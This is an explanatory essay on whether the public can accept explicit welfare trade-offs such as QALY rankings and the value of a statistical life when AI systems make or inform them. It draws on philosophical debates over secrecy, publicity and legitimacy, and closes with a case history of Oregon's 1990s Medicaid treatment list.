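# Public legitimacy when AI makes explicit trade-offs over human welfare

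## What an explicit trade-off over welfare is, and what legitimacy means

Public bodies never have enough money, staff or time to do everything that would lengthen or improve people's lives, so they have to choose among those things. A health service that pays for one drug leaves another unfunded. A transplant list puts one patient ahead of another. Setting a speed limit means accepting some deaths in return for shorter journeys. Officials make most of these choices without announcing them, and nobody publishes the names of the patients who went without. In an explicit trade-off, the decision-maker states how much of one good, such as years of life, people give up for another, such as money or other people's years of life.

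Agencies make trade-offs over welfare even when they don't state them. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University who has estimated the value of safety for US regulators since the 1980s, told The Journalist's Resource that the government placed some value on lives even before 1980, though a lower one than today. Agencies can also stop stating a trade-off they used to make explicit. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program recorded in *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar figure on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone in January 2026, though its rules still affect how much of both people breathe.

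### The QALY and cost per QALY

A health service needs a common unit to compare a hip replacement with a vaccine. The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which multiplies years of life by a weight for health, where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is full health. Two years at a weight of 0.5 make one QALY. Some health states carry negative weights because people judge them worse than being dead, as Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, a guide to the calculation.

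The weights come from surveys. Researchers may ask people how many years of life they would give up to escape a condition. Because these interviews are slow, researchers often instead give patients a short questionnaire on things such as mobility and pain, and convert the answers into a weight using values drawn from the general public.

A treatment's QALY gain is the number of QALYs a patient has with it minus the number the same patient would have had without it. The cost per QALY is the treatment's extra cost divided by that gain. The following example uses invented figures.

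| | Minor foot operation | Emergency heart operation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per patient | $200 | $40,000 |
| Without treatment | 4 years at weight 0.95 | Death |
| With treatment | 4 years at weight 1.0 | 10 years at weight 0.8 |
| QALYs gained | 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 | 10 × 0.8 = 8 |
| Cost per QALY | $1,000 | $5,000 |

Health economists call a list in this order a league table. According to *Ethical Resource Allocation in Policing*, it implies that money should go first to the cheapest QALYs, at the top. Here the foot operation ranks first, because for $40,000 the health service can buy either 200 foot operations, worth 40 QALYs in total, or save one life, worth 8. Charlton (2021) recounts in *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* that officials in Oregon had to reorder a real list of this kind because policy-makers and the public wanted appendectomies to come before tooth capping.

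People object to adding up health gains across patients because, although the arithmetic is correct, the step is a moral assumption. Turner and colleagues separate two kinds of premise in the method. Some concern how one person values their own health, for instance that a guaranteed extra year is worth the same to them as a 50% chance of two. Another is a value judgement about different people, that a QALY counts the same whoever receives it, which economists sum up as "a QALY is a QALY is a QALY". Ten more years of life then count as 10 QALYs for someone in full health but only 6 for someone whose disability carries a weight of 0.6. Older patients also have fewer years to gain. Economists have answered with variants, such as severity modifiers, which give extra value to health gains for the very ill. So the instruction to "maximise total health" is incomplete until somebody decides what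 goes into the total.

### The value of a statistical life

Safety regulators usually value reductions in the risk of death in money. Suppose that 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and that each would pay $500 to eliminate it. Removing the risk would prevent one death on average, and the group would pay 10,000 × $500 = $5 million for it. That sum is the value of a statistical life. *Valuing Reductions in Mortality Risk*, in the magazine Resources, gives this example and explains that the life is "statistical" because nobody knows in advance whose it will be.

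The value of a statistical life does not measure what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The EPA stresses this in *Mortality Risk Valuation* and has proposed dropping the term because it is easy to misread as a price on a person. Economists infer the value mostly from wages. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, put the average American worker's risk of dying on the job at about 1 in 25,000 a year and the extra pay for bearing it at about $360. Multiplying $360 by 25,000 gives $9 million. The US Department of Transportation now uses $14.2 million, under its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021).

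Richer people will pay more to avoid the same risk, so a regulator could in principle value their safety more highly. US agencies generally avoid this by applying one average value to everyone, but the overall test still compares total benefits with total costs and, as the EPA acknowledges, does not take into account who benefits and who bears the costs.

Refusing to use such a number can lead a regulator to give lives less weight. In 1982 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplaces, proposed a rule on warning workers about hazardous chemicals. According to Viscusi, the agency thought lives too sacred to value, so it counted only lost earnings and medical bills for each death. By that count, the rule's costs exceeded its benefits, and the White House budget office rejected it. Viscusi redid the analysis with a value of $3 million per statistical life,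 roughly ten times the agency's figure, and the rule passed.

### The rule of rescue

Viscusi told the US radio programme Marketplace (2019) that if a six-year-old girl falls down a well, nobody asks whether she is worth 10 million dollars or 20 million. "We're just gonna get her out," he said. In 1986, the medical ethicist Albert Jonsen gave the name "rule of rescue" to this strong urge to save an identifiable person in danger, whatever the cost. Charlton finds that most later definitions share three elements: the rescue brings a large benefit to someone facing death or serious harm, the rescuer can identify that person, and the rescuer accepts that other people will lose a good deal as a result.

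Philosophers disagree about whether the urge carries any moral weight. Being identifiable looks like a poor reason for special treatment. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* quotes McKie and Richardson, who ask why people lucky or manipulative enough to attract media attention should have a stronger claim on public resources. The dispute matters less for public acceptability, because even an unjustified urge can make a policy fail.

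The rule of rescue can also shape policy at an institution that rejects it. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to fund. NICE generally accepts new medicines at up to £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, a range that the government recently raised, but it accepts up to £100,000 to £300,000 for ultra-rare diseases. NICE maintains that it cannot apply the rule of rescue, but Charlton argues that its treatment of ultra-rare diseases accords with the rule. By 2021 NICE had appraised 13 drugs under that programme and recommended them all, some for conditions with only a handful of new patients a year. Research cited by Charlton estimates that producing one QALY elsewhere in the health service costs £5,000 to £15,000. Each QALY bought at the higher rates therefore displaces between 6 and 60 others, from patients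 who cannot be identified.

### Two senses of legitimacy

Someone who thinks a ranking is wrong may also think that the body behind it had no right to make it. That second complaint is about legitimacy. A decision-maker has normative legitimacy if it has the right to decide, and perceived legitimacy if the people affected believe it has that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the perceived sense to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that every system of authority rests on a belief among those who obey. The philosopher John Rawls used the normative sense to ask when coercive power is justified, and accepted that an institution may be legitimate and still unjust.

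Public approval and the right to decide often go together, but not always. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, point to Volkswagen and Enron, which the public thought were upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. They expect people to make this mistake more often with automated decisions, because software seems objective and its owners often keep its workings secret. High approval in a survey is therefore weak evidence of a right to decide. People can also reject a body that has every right to act.

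Public acceptability is a less demanding standard than either. A decision or rule meets it if the public would tolerate it once they knew about it. People tolerate many decisions from bodies whose authority they doubt, because opposing them isn't worth the trouble.

### Fair outcomes and fair procedures

In the example above, a patient refused the heart operation could complain that she deserved care more than the 200 people with sore feet did. She could also complain that nobody told her the rule, or that officials bent it for somebody else. Psychologists class the first complaint as one of distributive fairness (who gets what) and the other two as complaints of procedural fairness (how the decision was made). In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) describe a fair procedure as transparent, consistent and impartial. They treat adequate explanation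 and respectful treatment as a separate, "interactional" kind of justice, though many studies count these as part of procedural fairness.

They name equity, equality and need as the norms people use to judge whether an outcome is distributively just, and do not include maximizing total welfare. They also argue that a system can pass a formal fairness test, such as equal rates of favourable decisions across groups, and still seem unjust to the people subject to it. Their framework is at an early stage, and the experiments are still to come. Stone and Mittelstadt caution, on normative grounds, that fairness describes how someone uses power but doesn't explain why they should hold it.

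### How researchers measure perceived legitimacy

Surveys are the most common way to measure legitimacy. *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), a study of job interviews conducted by AI, measured procedural justice with seven statements and distributive justice with four, each on a five-point scale of agreement. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) used a less detailed measure. It averaged agreement with three statements: that recommendations by AI systems are trustworthy, generally fair and generally unbiased. The average was 2.92 out of 5. A score like that reflects general attitudes toward AI and can't show how people would react to a particular refusal.

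A more demanding measure is what political scientists call "losers' consent", people's acceptance of a decision as legitimate even though they opposed it. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, measured it among 181 online participants, all of whom saw decisions go against their stated preferences on matters such as the minimum wage. The study comes closer to the problem of a health ranking, where somebody always loses. But its participants had less at stake than a patient whose life may depend on a ranking, because the result did not affect their wages.

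Behaviour with real stakes is evidence of legitimacy, including whether people comply, protest or sue, and whether the authority backs down. In 2002 the EPA tried an analysis that placed a lower value on older people's lives. A "political firestorm" followed, as Resources put it, and the agency gave up adjusting for age. Viscusi describes how juries imposed very large punitive damages on carmakers that had weighed the cost of safety measures against deaths, and suggests that General Motors learned from this to avoid such analysis altogether.

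All of these signs can mislead. People may comply because they have no alternative. A protest may come from a small, well-organised group, and a reversal shows that officials gave way to pressure, but not what most people thought.

### Three roles for an AI system

An AI system can make predictions for use in a rule that people wrote. A health service might decide to rank patients by expected QALYs, for example, and use a model to estimate how long each would survive. The system can also set the weights itself, such as how much a year of an old man's life counts relative to a year of a child's. Or it can advise an official, who accepts or rejects its recommendation. The public could object to a wrong estimate in the first case, a value judgement that no accountable person made in the second, and an official who approves recommendations without scrutinising them in the third.

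In practice the roles overlap. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, notes that programmers who turn a vague policy into code often have to fill its gaps, and so make policy themselves. It also describes systems that learn to copy past human judgements. Such a system adopts whatever weights those judgements contained, whether or not anyone stated them.

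Advice can also involve a trade-off over welfare. COMPAS is a risk-scoring tool that American judges have consulted when deciding whom to detain before trial. Although the judge makes the decision, Stone and Mittelstadt argue that the tool gave its maker, Northpointe, influence over detention that had belonged to the state. Anyone who acts on predictions of reoffending must also decide how many people to lock up needlessly to prevent one more crime. Reasonable people disagree about that number, and more accurate predictions will not resolve their disagreement.

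An AI system given the $40,000 from the earlier example and told to produce as many QALYs as it can will choose the 200 foot operations, and the heart patient will die. Could the public accept a system with that aim, or must someone first change or limit the aim? And how much would procedure add? The patient's family, and voters who read about the case, might accept the same refusal more readily from a health service that had published its rule, heard their side and offered an appeal.

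## Arguments about whether good outcomes are enough

### Judging a ranking by its results

People who judge a policy only by its results would tell the heart patient's family that the foot operations produce 32 more QALYs for the same money. Their argument is stronger when lives are at stake on both sides. If one way of ranking patients saves more people than another, an official who refuses to use it lets the extra people die. Philosophers call this view consequentialism. Its best-known form is utilitarianism. In its simplest version, the right act is the one that produces the most total happiness.

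On the view that good outcomes are enough, public anger matters only through its effects. Suppose, with invented figures, that a transplant registry adopts a rule that saves 100 more lives a year, but news of the rule discourages some people from donating organs. On this view, the registry should keep the rule if the lost donations lead to 40 deaths a year, but drop it if they lead to 150. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) warn in *“Just” accuracy?* that patients may lose trust in a registry that cannot explain why it passed them over, and that this could threaten public support for transplantation as a whole.

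Peter Singer, probably the best-known living utilitarian, answers a similar complaint in the same way. Some critics say that telling the rich to give away far more than they do now will bring all morality into disrepute. In a passage that Pomona College reproduces, Singer replies that the question is which policy "will produce the best consequences", and that we ought to preach a milder morality if doing so gets more help to the poor.

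Anyone who rejects the registry's rule has to say what justifies losing those lives, and "people don't like it" is a poor answer. But officials can't observe the 40 or the 150 in advance. They have to forecast the public's reaction, and they are often the same people who designed the rule. The EPA presumably did not expect a public outcry when it tried adjusting for age.

The example also has the awkward implication that the registry would save all 100 if it could keep the rule secret, since the 40 deaths happen because people find out about it.

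### Keeping the true rule secret

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held in *The Methods of Ethics* that a utilitarian may be right to do, and "privately recommend", something that it would be wrong to advocate openly. He thought an act might even be right only because nobody would hear of it.

Sidgwick argued that a rule may be worth having even if a few breaches of it do some good, provided the breaches stay few. An army marching across a bridge may break it, but that doesn't show that a single traveller does any damage. Common sense already accepts this reasoning about celibacy. The human race would end if everybody chose it, but nobody blames a person who stays single, because there is no danger of too many people doing the same. Sidgwick saw no formal reason why a utilitarian could not also rely on other people's moral feelings, and break a rule because everyone else could be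 trusted to keep it.

He thought the utilitarian should also keep the doctrine of secrecy itself secret. Most people find the idea of a secret morality repugnant, and he thought their repugnance useful because it discourages them from hiding their misdeeds. He added that a utilitarian might reasonably want "the vulgar" to stay away from the whole system, because they would get its calculations wrong.

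His caveats were large. He thought that a conscientious person could very rarely be sure that breaking a useful rule would do no harm on the whole, and that concealment usually makes the concealer less truthful. He also thought the paradox would vanish in a society of enlightened utilitarians, because nobody could expect others to act on different principles. These caveats count more heavily against a public body than against a private person. A registry is more like the army than the traveller, because it applies its rule thousands of times, through staff who talk and to patients who compare notes.

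### Williams's attack

The philosopher Bernard Williams remarked that Sidgwick pursued these conclusions "with masochistic thoroughness". *Rejecting the Publicity Condition* (Eggleston, 2013) recounts that Williams and the economist Amartya Sen named the outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residence of a colonial governor. Under it, an elite works out what is best for everyone and runs a society in which the majority may not share its beliefs.

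Some utilitarians, notably R. M. Hare, proposed that people should follow simple moral rules in daily life and reserve utilitarian calculation for calm reflection. Williams and Sen questioned whether anyone could live this way and asked who would do the reflecting. If the same person follows the rules and does the calculating, it is unclear why her attachment to honesty would survive knowing that honesty is only a useful device. If different people do each, society needs institutions to keep the two groups apart, and those institutions will themselves change what people want and believe. A utilitarian who leaves out these institutions and their effects has not described a government that could carry out the calculation.

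This is a good reason to doubt that secrecy would work, but it is less clear that it shows secrecy to be wrong. In *Government House Moral Theory* (2021), a chapter of a book on secrecy in government, Brian Kogelmann searched Williams's writings for an argument that officials must not hide the moral theories behind their policies. He started out sympathetic to such a ban but concluded that none of the arguments he found could support it.

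Philip Pettit's theory of freedom may offer a stronger argument that good outcomes are not enough. Pettit holds that a person is unfree when somebody else has arbitrary power over her, even if that person is kind and never uses it. Officials who rank patients by a hidden rule seem to have that kind of power. Eggleston replies that Pettit calls power arbitrary when nothing forces it to serve the interests people have in common, so if a secret rule did serve those interests, it is not obvious that Pettit could object.

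### Rawls's demand for public principles

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place in it they would occupy. He required them to assume that everyone would know the principles as well as if they had all agreed to them. A principle that does good only while people are ignorant of it would fail this test. Rawls traced this requirement of openness to Kant. He thought it had to be justified by the reasonableness of the theory as a whole, and did not claim that it follows from the meaning of the word "morality".

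Rawls thought that all the traditional conceptions of justice, including utilitarianism, could satisfy this condition. A health service that published its QALY rule and applied it would pass. Whether people who know the rule can accept living under it is a harder question. Later in the book, Rawls argues, roughly as the heart patient does, that it is too much to ask people to accept worse prospects throughout their lives merely because others will gain more.

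Eggleston rejects the publicity condition in all three versions he distinguishes. The weakest excludes only moral theories that could, in some circumstances, require everyone to stop believing them. A stricter version excludes theories that could require this of some people. Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, calls such theories esoteric, meaning that if one of them is true, it gives some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it. Rawls's version is stricter still, because everyone must also acknowledge the principles openly.

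Eggleston argues first that the condition begs the question. Consequentialists judge teaching a theory by its effects, as they judge any other act, so a critic who exempts teaching from that test has assumed that consequentialism is false. Eggleston's second argument is that hardly any theory could meet the condition. Someone might be able to prevent a catastrophe only by doing something that would also make everybody give up theory T. If T requires people to prevent catastrophes when they can do so with little sacrifice, it requires her to act, and so T fails the condition. Eggleston makes a similar argument against Kant. The only theories that could pass are those that rank their own survival above every other value, including people's lives.

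Eggleston's second argument is valid, but it has little bearing on a health service. He grants that his cases are unlikely to arise and says their possibility is enough for his purpose, but an official deciding whether to publish a funding rule needs a policy for ordinary years. His first argument matters more, because it means that anyone who demands openness has to defend it as a moral claim with drawbacks of its own.

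A consequentialist can also accept the demand for publicity. Hooker (2010), in *Publicity in morality*, defends a theory that applies the test of consequences mainly to rules and requires those rules to be suitable for public acceptance. On this view, a registry's rule is wrong if it works only in secret. Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek sided with Sidgwick and criticized Hooker's publicity requirement.

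### Why societies keep changing the method

In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the American legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt examined how societies ration things that people die without. They distinguished the decision about how much of a scarce good to provide from the decision about who gets it. People often treat the amount as a fact of nature, which makes the deaths look like bad luck.

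Every method of choosing the recipients conflicts with something people value. A market lets the rich buy survival. A public agency with written criteria has to state explicitly that some patients matter less. A body like a jury, which gives no reasons, avoids saying this, but people soon suspect it of prejudice. Relying on custom works only as long as nobody examines it. A lottery treats everyone equally, so it ignores differences that many people think important, such as having young children.

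Calabresi and Bobbitt argue that societies move from one method of allocating scarce resources to the next as the faults of the current one become plain. They saw a purpose in these changes, which keep a society from abandoning any of its values for good. Kidney dialysis in the United States was one of their examples. In the early 1960s, an anonymous committee in Seattle, made up mostly of lay people, chose which patients would get the few available machines. Reports that it weighed things like income and churchgoing caused an outcry. In 1972, Congress agreed to pay for the treatment of almost everyone with kidney failure. That ended the open choice among kidney patients, but the government still had to find the money.

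The thesis is almost too flexible to be a good explanation. It fits any change of method, and it also fits a long period without change if the method's faults have yet to show. But it casts doubt on the hope that publishing a rule settles matters. Publishing the rule satisfies the wish for honesty, but it also reveals whose life counts for less, which is what people find hardest to bear.

### Accountability for reasonableness

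Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, developed the most influential proposal for making such choices in the open. They began in the 1990s with American health insurers that refused to pay for treatments. Daniels had argued in 1994 that moral principles leave some rationing problems unsolved, such as how much priority the sickest should get and when many small benefits outweigh one large one. Because fair-minded people disagree about these questions, he and Sabin looked for a process that such people could accept even when they lost. They called it accountability for reasonableness, and NICE has drawn on it.

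It has four conditions. The decision-maker must publish its decisions and the reasons for them. Fair-minded people must be able to recognise those reasons as relevant to meeting varied health needs within a limited budget. Patients must be able to appeal, and the decision-maker must be ready to revise its policy when new evidence or arguments come up. Finally, regulation or a binding voluntary scheme must enforce the first three conditions.

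The heart patient would gain a good deal, though she might still die. She would learn the rule and could argue that the estimate of ten more years was too low for her, and a regulator would protect her right to a hearing.

Critics object that the four conditions don't settle which relevant reasons should decide a case. Two health services could meet all four and still fund different treatments. One ranks treatments by cost per QALY and pays for the foot treatment, while the other gives priority to people in danger of death and pays for the heart treatment. Fair-minded people would call both reasons relevant. The relevance condition rules out refusing the heart patient because of her religion, but it permits either of these reasons, and whether she lives depends on which one the service adopts.

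Daniels could answer that this is the purpose of the scheme: he wanted a process because the principles do not settle every case. That is a fair answer, but the process can make a decision easier to accept without making it right. Somebody still has to choose the weights, so a great deal depends on who sits on the committee and whom they regard as fair-minded.

### Decisions that people cannot follow

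Publishing the reasons for a decision assumes that a person can understand them. The legal philosopher John Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that government by algorithm, which he calls "algocracy", puts this in doubt. He adapted the philosopher David Estlund's argument against rule by experts, which holds that even if some people know best, others can reasonably reject that as a sufficient reason to be ruled by them. Danaher held that a legitimate public procedure must let people take part in it and understand it. He argued that both become harder as algorithms grow more complex, so a government that relies on them loses legitimacy even when their decisions are more accurate than the ones they replace. He considered remedies such as human review but doubted that they would keep up with the growing complexity.

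Few citizens understand the tax code or drug licensing either, which is a difficulty for Danaher. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) makes the related point that the brain's workings are at least as obscure as a language model's. Engel answers that people have thousands of years of practice dealing with other people and almost none with language models. This is a difference in familiarity, so it may shrink.

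Alex John London defended opaque systems in medicine in 2019, and Rueda and colleagues set out his case before replying to it. Doctors have long prescribed aspirin and lithium without fully knowing why these drugs work. London argues that patients are protected by careful testing that shows the drugs do work, and he would hold AI to the same standard. In his view, if trials confirm that a system is accurate, an explanation is unnecessary, and insisting on one may do harm by forcing doctors to use a less accurate system.

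Rueda and colleagues accept much of this for diagnosis but resist it for rationing. Their example is liver allocation. For two decades most countries have given livers to the patients at greatest risk of dying on the waiting list, using a score called MELD that combines three blood measurements. Britain moved to a formula with 28 variables, 7 about the donor and 21 about the recipient, designed to send each liver where it will last longest. The formula is harder to understand, but it is linear, so a doctor can still see how much each variable contributed. Neural networks could predict better still because they pick up interactions between variables that a linear formula misses, but nobody can state how much each variable contributed to their predictions.

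One objection to using black-box systems to allocate organs is that they may rely on information that was meant to be excluded. Programmers can remove ethnicity, occupation and address from the data, but a network may reconstruct them from combinations of clinical measurements. A patient who is refused a liver then cannot know whether her postcode affected the decision. Rueda and colleagues concede that removing this indirect information would make the matching less accurate and could waste organs.

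The comparison with lithium breaks down here, because a patient who takes lithium doesn't deprive anyone else of treatment, whereas a liver given to one patient is lost to another. Still, Rueda and colleagues' practical advice is milder than the claim in their subtitle that fairness "demands explainability". They would allow an opaque system when there is enough for everyone, for instance when there are three livers and three or fewer compatible patients. They also separate the prediction from the decision. A hospital that can't explain how the network estimated a patient's survival can still explain why it uses the network, what precautions the developer took against bias, and which ethical criteria govern the distribution. London could accept all of that. The remaining dispute is whether a rejected patient may demand more than this. Rueda and colleagues note that accurate systems that people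 can also understand already exist for some medical tasks.

### Who has the authority to decide

A system could be accurate and fully explained and still be run by someone with no right to run it. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of a friend who spends impulsively and invests badly. You would manage the friend's money better, fairly and with the best intentions, but that doesn't entitle you to do it.

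As Engel describes it, German constitutional law turns a similar idea into two requirements. If the state interferes with someone's freedom or property, a statute must expressly allow it. And the person who exercises public power must be an official whose appointment leads back, through the government and parliament, to the voters. As an exception, a private body may exercise delegated power if there is an explicit justification, such as its superior expertise. An agency that let a company's model settle cases without a statute would fail the first requirement. Even with a statute, it could fail the second if its officials merely signed what the model produced. A lawyer for the heart patient would also need to show that refusing a treatment interferes with freedom or property.

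Good results carry some weight even where authority is missing. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of laws against murder in apartheid South Africa. The regime had no right to rule, but it was still permissible for it to stop people killing each other. Similarly, a hospital might be justified in using an unauthorised triage system during a disaster, but this would not give it the right to keep using the system.

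They find that consent rarely works as a source of authority when the stakes are high, because a patient can't choose another transplant list. They also expect little from justifications that no reasonable person could reject, which are available for basic rights but seldom for details such as an acceptable error rate. They are cautiously hopeful about democratic authorisation, in which every citizen has an equal influence on who gets the power, but they do not promise that it will lead to better or fairer decisions.

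### Acceptability as a means and as something owed

A utilitarian and a follower of Rawls may both want the registry to publish its rule and hear appeals. The utilitarian wants this because a programme that people hate won't last, and so will stop saving lives. The follower of Rawls thinks the registry owes patients both. The best-known version of this second view comes from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who argued that moral principles are those no one could reasonably reject, so whoever acts on them must be able to justify them to each person affected. Eggleston describes this as justification "face to face".

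Surveys of what people want cannot settle which of the two is right, though they can help show how people think. Engel reports an experiment in which participants earned money at a tedious task and were meant to pay 30% of it as a tax, which went to organisations from a list of ten. They could pay for more influence over which organisations received the money. The more influence a scheme offered, the more they would spend to join it, and the more honestly they paid the tax. Most also expected, correctly, that others would choose organisations they liked. Engel and his co-authors concluded that participants mainly wanted to steer the money, although their behaviour could also suggest a wish to take part for its own sake. The stakes were small and most of the participants were students.

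The two views conflict over how to allocate livers for transplant. Rueda and colleagues cite research by Nussberger and others in which people valued both accuracy and explanation, but tended to choose accuracy when they couldn't have both, in cases such as allocating scarce medical treatment. They also cite two citizens' juries, most of whose members preferred the more accurate system for kidney transplants and the more explainable one in criminal justice. Suppose a registry adopts an accurate network that nobody can interpret, most people approve, and donations hold steady. A patient whom the network has ranked too low to get a liver in time asks for the reason.

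If acceptability is only a means to good outcomes, the registry has already secured it, and the patient's question matters only if her complaint might spread. If acceptability is owed to her, the approval of people who were never refused a liver does not answer her question. Rueda and colleagues hold that the hospital owes her at least an explanation, and write that ethical disputes "cannot be solved in referendum mode". Giving an explanation would usually require little sacrifice. But the only way to tell her exactly what counted against her might be to return to a simpler formula that saves five fewer people a year. Whoever chose that formula would have to be able to justify it face to face to those five people's families.

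## Case history: Oregon's ranking of medical treatments

### Why the state made a list

Oregon is the only American state that has publicly ranked treatments to decide what Medicaid, the health programme for poor people, covers. The federal and state governments fund Medicaid together, and each state runs its own programme under federal rules. In 1987 the Oregon legislature stopped paying for most organ transplants through Medicaid. Later that year Coby Howard, a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia, needed a bone-marrow transplant. Medicaid refused to pay, and he died in December amid heavy publicity.

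John Kitzhaber, then president of the state senate, also worked as an emergency-room doctor. As Bodenheimer (1997) recounts in *The Oregon Health Plan*, Kitzhaber saw people who had lost Medicaid arrive with serious illnesses that doctors could have treated earlier. A state that is short of money can cover fewer people, pay doctors less or pay for fewer treatments. Kitzhaber thought that dropping people was the worst option, and that low fees already kept many doctors from seeing Medicaid patients. That left paying for fewer treatments, and he hoped a ranked list would lead the state to cut the least effective ones first.

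The legislature passed his plan in 1989. Everyone below the federal poverty line would qualify for Medicaid, up from 57%. An independent commission would rank treatments from most to least important. The legislature would decide how far down the list to fund, but could not change the order. If money ran short, the state would have to find more or drop treatments from the bottom of the list. It could not remove people from Medicaid or cut doctors' fees.

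### The formula of 1990

The commission had 11 unpaid members: five physicians, a public health nurse, a social worker and four consumers of health care. They matched conditions with treatments, such as appendicitis with appendectomy, and gave each of about 1,600 pairs a score:

score = C / (NB × D)

Here C is the cost of the treatment, NB is its net benefit (the average improvement in a patient's quality of life, on a scale from 0 to 1) and D is the number of years the benefit lasts. Multiplying NB by D gives the QALYs gained, so the score is the cost per QALY, and treatments with the lowest scores were placed at the top of the list.

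The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, described the data behind the ranking in its *Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992). Terdal (2024), a campaigner against QALYs, later sent the evaluation to the Oregon legislature with his testimony, *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*. Costs came mostly from Medicaid records, and the commission rounded each to the midpoint of one of 14 ranges. Few treatments had good published studies, so about 50 groups of doctors and other practitioners estimated how patients would be doing after five years, with and without treatment. To value those outcomes, the commission telephoned 1,001 Oregonians and asked them to rate 29 limitations and symptoms from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health).

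The Office's worked example is surgery for children with chronic ear infections.

| State after five years | Value | Chance if untreated | Chance if treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 0 | 15% | 1% |
| Trouble thinking or learning, and limits on recreation | 0.571 | 25% | 5% |
| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 0.783 | 10% | 3% |
| Full health | 1 | 50% | 91% |
| Average value | | 0.721 | 0.962 |

The net benefit is 0.962 − 0.721 = 0.241. The commission assumed this benefit would last 69 years, until the patient was 75, for a total of 16.6 QALYs. The operation costs $1,500, or about $90 per QALY.

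The first list became public in May 1990, and people hated it. According to *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, by DiPrete and Coffman, two officials who worked on the plan, the list ranked cheap, effective treatments for minor problems, such as teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking, above moderately effective treatments for very serious ones. According to a hostile essay in The American Prospect, thumb-sucking and acute headaches ranked much higher than cystic fibrosis, AIDS care was at the bottom, and childhood immunisations were missing. Perry and Hotze (2011) write in *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services* that the state might have paid for tooth caps but not for appendicitis surgery.

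David Eddy, a physician who specialised in cost-effectiveness analysis, defended the exercise in a 1991 article, which Baker (1999) summarises in a set of lecture notes, *Cost-Effectiveness Articles*. An appendectomy scored $122 per QALY. Capping a tooth with exposed pulp ranked nearly as high as surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal. Eddy thought some critics had ignored that the surgery cost as much as 105 tooth caps. He also pointed out that nobody would need the analysis if they already knew which treatments mattered most.

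The list conflicted with the judgment of every commissioner, physicians and lay members alike, and they abandoned the formula.

### Categories, then reordering by hand

For its next list, the commission started from public values. It held 12 hearings, and a non-profit group ran 47 community meetings, which about 1,000 people attended. Those attending the meetings were unrepresentative of the public. Two-thirds were health workers, and only 5% were on Medicaid, the programme whose benefits were at stake.

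The commissioners then divided all treatments into 17 categories. Each commissioner scored every category from 1 to 10 for its value to society, its value to a person who might need it and its necessity to a basic health package. They compared, discussed and revised their scores. Treatments that save people from an acute, deadly illness and restore them to full health came first, so appendectomy now belonged to the top category. Maternity care came second. Infertility treatment was fifteenth, and treatments that do little or nothing for quality of life were last.

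Within each category the commission ranked treatments by net benefit. Finally the members went through the list line by line and moved treatments that seemed out of place, considering cost among other things. Staff thought this had affected about a quarter of the treatments, but the Office of Technology Assessment found that 53% had moved at least 25 lines and 24% had moved at least 100. The moves changed whether Medicaid would cover 60 treatments, adding 30 and excluding 30. The finished 1991 list had 709 lines, and the legislature agreed to fund the first 587.

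Little of the cost-effectiveness ranking survived. In *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness* (1996), Tengs, Meyer and colleagues compared four versions of the list with published cost-effectiveness estimates. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, was −0.08 for the 1990 list, +0.39 for 1991, +0.25 for 1992 and +0.24 for 1993. Even at the highest correlation, cost-effectiveness accounts for only about 15% of the variation in rank.

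The −0.08 is surprising because the one list that Oregon built by a cost-effectiveness formula had no relation to researchers' findings on cost-effectiveness, while the 1991 list, which treated cost as a secondary consideration, came closer. The 1991 list probably did better because the commissioners favoured treatments that work well, and these are often good value too. However, the comparison covers only treatments that had been studied, which may not be typical.

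### Why the first list failed

David Hadorn, a physician whose *Oregon priority setting process* describes the exercise, blamed the ranking's absurd-looking results on a conflict with the rule of rescue. People will not accept a ranking that puts cheap, minor treatments above life-saving ones when they can picture the patient who dies. If Hadorn is right, better data would have changed which placements looked absurd, but some would still have looked that way.

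Eddy thought the state had carried out the method badly. According to Baker's summary, Eddy found that the categories were too broad and that the estimates of outcomes and durations contained errors. *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter responding to Eddy's article, also cites mistakes in the cost data and vague definitions of the health states.

The surviving data give Eddy considerable support. More than a third of the answers to the telephone survey were inconsistent. On average, respondents took 0.114 off the value of a life for losses of consciousness from seizures, blackouts or coma, but 0.215 for excess weight or facial acne. The ear operation's rank also depends on a doubtful guess that 15% of untreated patients would die within five years. If only 1% died, as with treatment, and the others were healthy, the net benefit would fall to 0.101 and the cost per QALY would rise to about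 $215. The operation would then rank well behind appendectomy, at $122, instead of ahead of it.

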